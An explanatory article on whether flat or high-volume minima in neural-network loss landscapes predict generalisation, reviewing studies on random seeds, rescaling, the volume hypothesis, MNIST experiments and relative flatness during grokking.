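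The random seed may matter less on ordinary text as language models get larger. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that predictions from models trained with different seeds became more alike early in training and then diverged sharply. Larger models later grew more alike again, but smaller ones did not. Models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, so large models could still differ on unusual inputs.

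### The case for flat minima

If the shape of the landscape around a solution showed how well it generalises, researchers could identify bad solutions without knowing which unusual inputs to test. The oldest proposal of this kind, from the 1990s, is that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) explains this intuitively by treating the test loss as roughly a perturbed copy of the training loss. If the perturbation moves a minimum with curvature h by 0.1, the loss at the original solution rises by about ½h(0.1)², which is 0.01 if h is 2 and 1 if h is 200.

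Huang and Deng describe a more rigorous argument based on PAC-Bayes bounds, which put an upper limit on the average test loss of a network whose parameters are drawn at random from around a solution. If the solution lies in a flat minimum, the draws can spread widely while the training loss stays low, which tightens the bound.

The main objection, which Dinh and colleagues raised in 2017, is that we can change a network's sharpness without changing what it computes. In the (ab − 1)² landscape, the curvature across the valley of solutions is 2(a² + b²). It is 4 at a = b = 1 and about 200 at a = 10 and b = 0.1, although the output is the same for every input. The same kind of rescaling works in ReLU networks, where multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves its contribution unchanged.

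Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, point out that there is a limit to how flat this trick can make a solution. In the example above, no solution has a curvature below 4. For two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, they prove that a certain class of bad solutions can never be as flat as the flattest one. With ReLU and n training examples, these solutions remain at least about √n times as sharp as the flattest (100 times for 10,000 examples), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If there is little noise and the network can represent the target well, the flattest solutions always generalise.

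This supports the link between flatness and generalisation only for the flattest solutions, and doesn't prove that a somewhat flatter solution will generalise better than another. Vardhan and colleagues also cite counterexamples with discrete inputs, including a version of XOR, where some of the flattest solutions do not generalise. Among the BERT copies, sharpness predicted performance on the misleading sentence pairs much less well than the clusters did.

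### The case for large volumes

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that doubling a minimum's width in every direction multiplies its volume by 2^N, where N is the number of parameters. For 1,000 parameters, that is a factor of about 10³⁰¹. Training could therefore end up in wide minima simply because they take up most of the parameter space. The volume hypothesis holds that almost any method of fitting the data would find a solution that generalises well, because such solutions occupy far more of the space than those that don't.

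Earlier tests of the volume hypothesis disagreed. One group drew weights at random until a network fitted its data, and found that these networks generalised worse than ones trained by SGD. Another group estimated the volumes with methods from physics and found that typical solutions often generalised about as well as those found by SGD, or better. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that the first group used at most 32 training examples, while the second used far more.

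Pakman and colleagues tested the range in between on networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1, so that measuring a volume means counting solutions. These networks had at least 76,000 weights, which makes counting the solutions directly impossible. They instead used a random walk that changes a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has often visited. How strongly the walk must avoid each combination in order to visit them all equally often gives an estimate of how many solutions that combination contains.

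The advantage of gradient-based training over a random solution generally shrank as the number of training images rose from 30 to 300 to 600. This suggests that SGD's bias towards certain solutions matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture explains more of the generalisation as data increase. The experiments used only small image classifiers, so Pakman and colleagues leave open whether the same is true of language models.

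Their hypothesis is about the total volume of all the solutions that generalise well, which could be large even if the volume around each one is small. Fan and colleagues measure the volume around one solution at a time.

### Better solutions that are sharper

Fan and colleagues measured that volume by moving a network's parameters in 500 random directions and recording how far the parameters could move before the training loss passed a threshold, usually 0.1. They used the same landscape to compare solutions trained on different amounts of data.

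A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images classified 97.7 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 67.5 per cent for one trained on 60 images. Both networks fit the 60 images, but in the landscape defined by those images alone, the better network's solution was sharper and had a much smaller volume. The flatter solution is easier to find, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but it generalises worse.

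Adding data shrinks nearly all solutions in the landscape, because new examples rule out changes that used to be harmless. Those that generalise poorly shrink faster or stop fitting the data altogether, so a solution that was comparatively small with 60 images can be the largest one left with 60,000.

When the amount of data was fixed, flatter solutions tended to generalise better. Small batches and a training method that seeks flat minima both led to minima with larger volumes and somewhat higher test accuracy. Training with extra, wrongly labelled images led to sharp solutions that generalised badly. So in a small-data landscape, a few sharp solutions are excellent and most are probably poor, but we can't tell them apart by sharpness.

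Fan and colleagues also followed a network during grokking. Its volume shrank steadily even while test accuracy stayed flat, so the network was moving towards a sharper solution long before it began to generalise.

### Is flatness necessary?

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) also study grokking in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, but seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They use relative flatness, a measure that considers only the weights that turn a network's final internal features into its answer. It multiplies the curvature for these weights by products of the weights themselves, and a low value means a flat solution. In the (ab − 1)² example, with a as the final weight, the curvature for a is 2b², and multiplying by a² gives 2(ab)². This equals 2 at every solution because ab = 1, so the rescaling trick doesn't change it.

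In a transformer learning modular arithmetic, the measure stayed high while the network memorised its training data and fell steeply when it began to generalise. Han and colleagues then rewarded image networks for being sharp. On CIFAR-10, the reward limited accuracy on new images to about 60 per cent, compared with a best of about 78 per cent without it. In another run, they removed the reward after 200 passes through the data, and accuracy then rose steeply.

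The paper concludes that relative flatness is "potentially necessary", and the result doesn't support calling it necessary. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a network with 60 per cent accuracy generalises far better than chance. The reward for sharpness may also have done harm in other ways. For a two-way classifier with one feature, the measure equals z²p(1 − p), where z is the network's score for a class and p is the resulting probability. It is 0.42 at z = 2 but only 0.005 at z = 10, so rewarding sharpness discourages the network from becoming confident. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their reward conflicts with the ordinary training loss.

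The two sets of measurements are compatible because Fan and colleagues measure volume across all the parameters, while Han and colleagues measure rescaled curvature in one layer. Suppose that, during training, a solution becomes twice as wide in one direction in the final layer and half as wide in ten directions in earlier layers. The curvature in the final-layer direction falls to a quarter of its earlier value, but the total volume shrinks by a factor of 512. A network could become flatter by one measure and sharper by the other as it groks.

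The broader claim that good generalisation requires a flat minimum conflicts with the MNIST results if flatness means volume over all the parameters. The results do not yet count against relative flatness, because Fan and colleagues did not measure it and the theory behind it assumes that the training examples represent the full range of data, which 60 images hardly do. A direct test would calculate both volume and relative flatness for the same networks, using enough data to make that assumption reasonable. If the networks that generalised best were sharp by both measures, relative flatness could not be necessary for good generalisation either.
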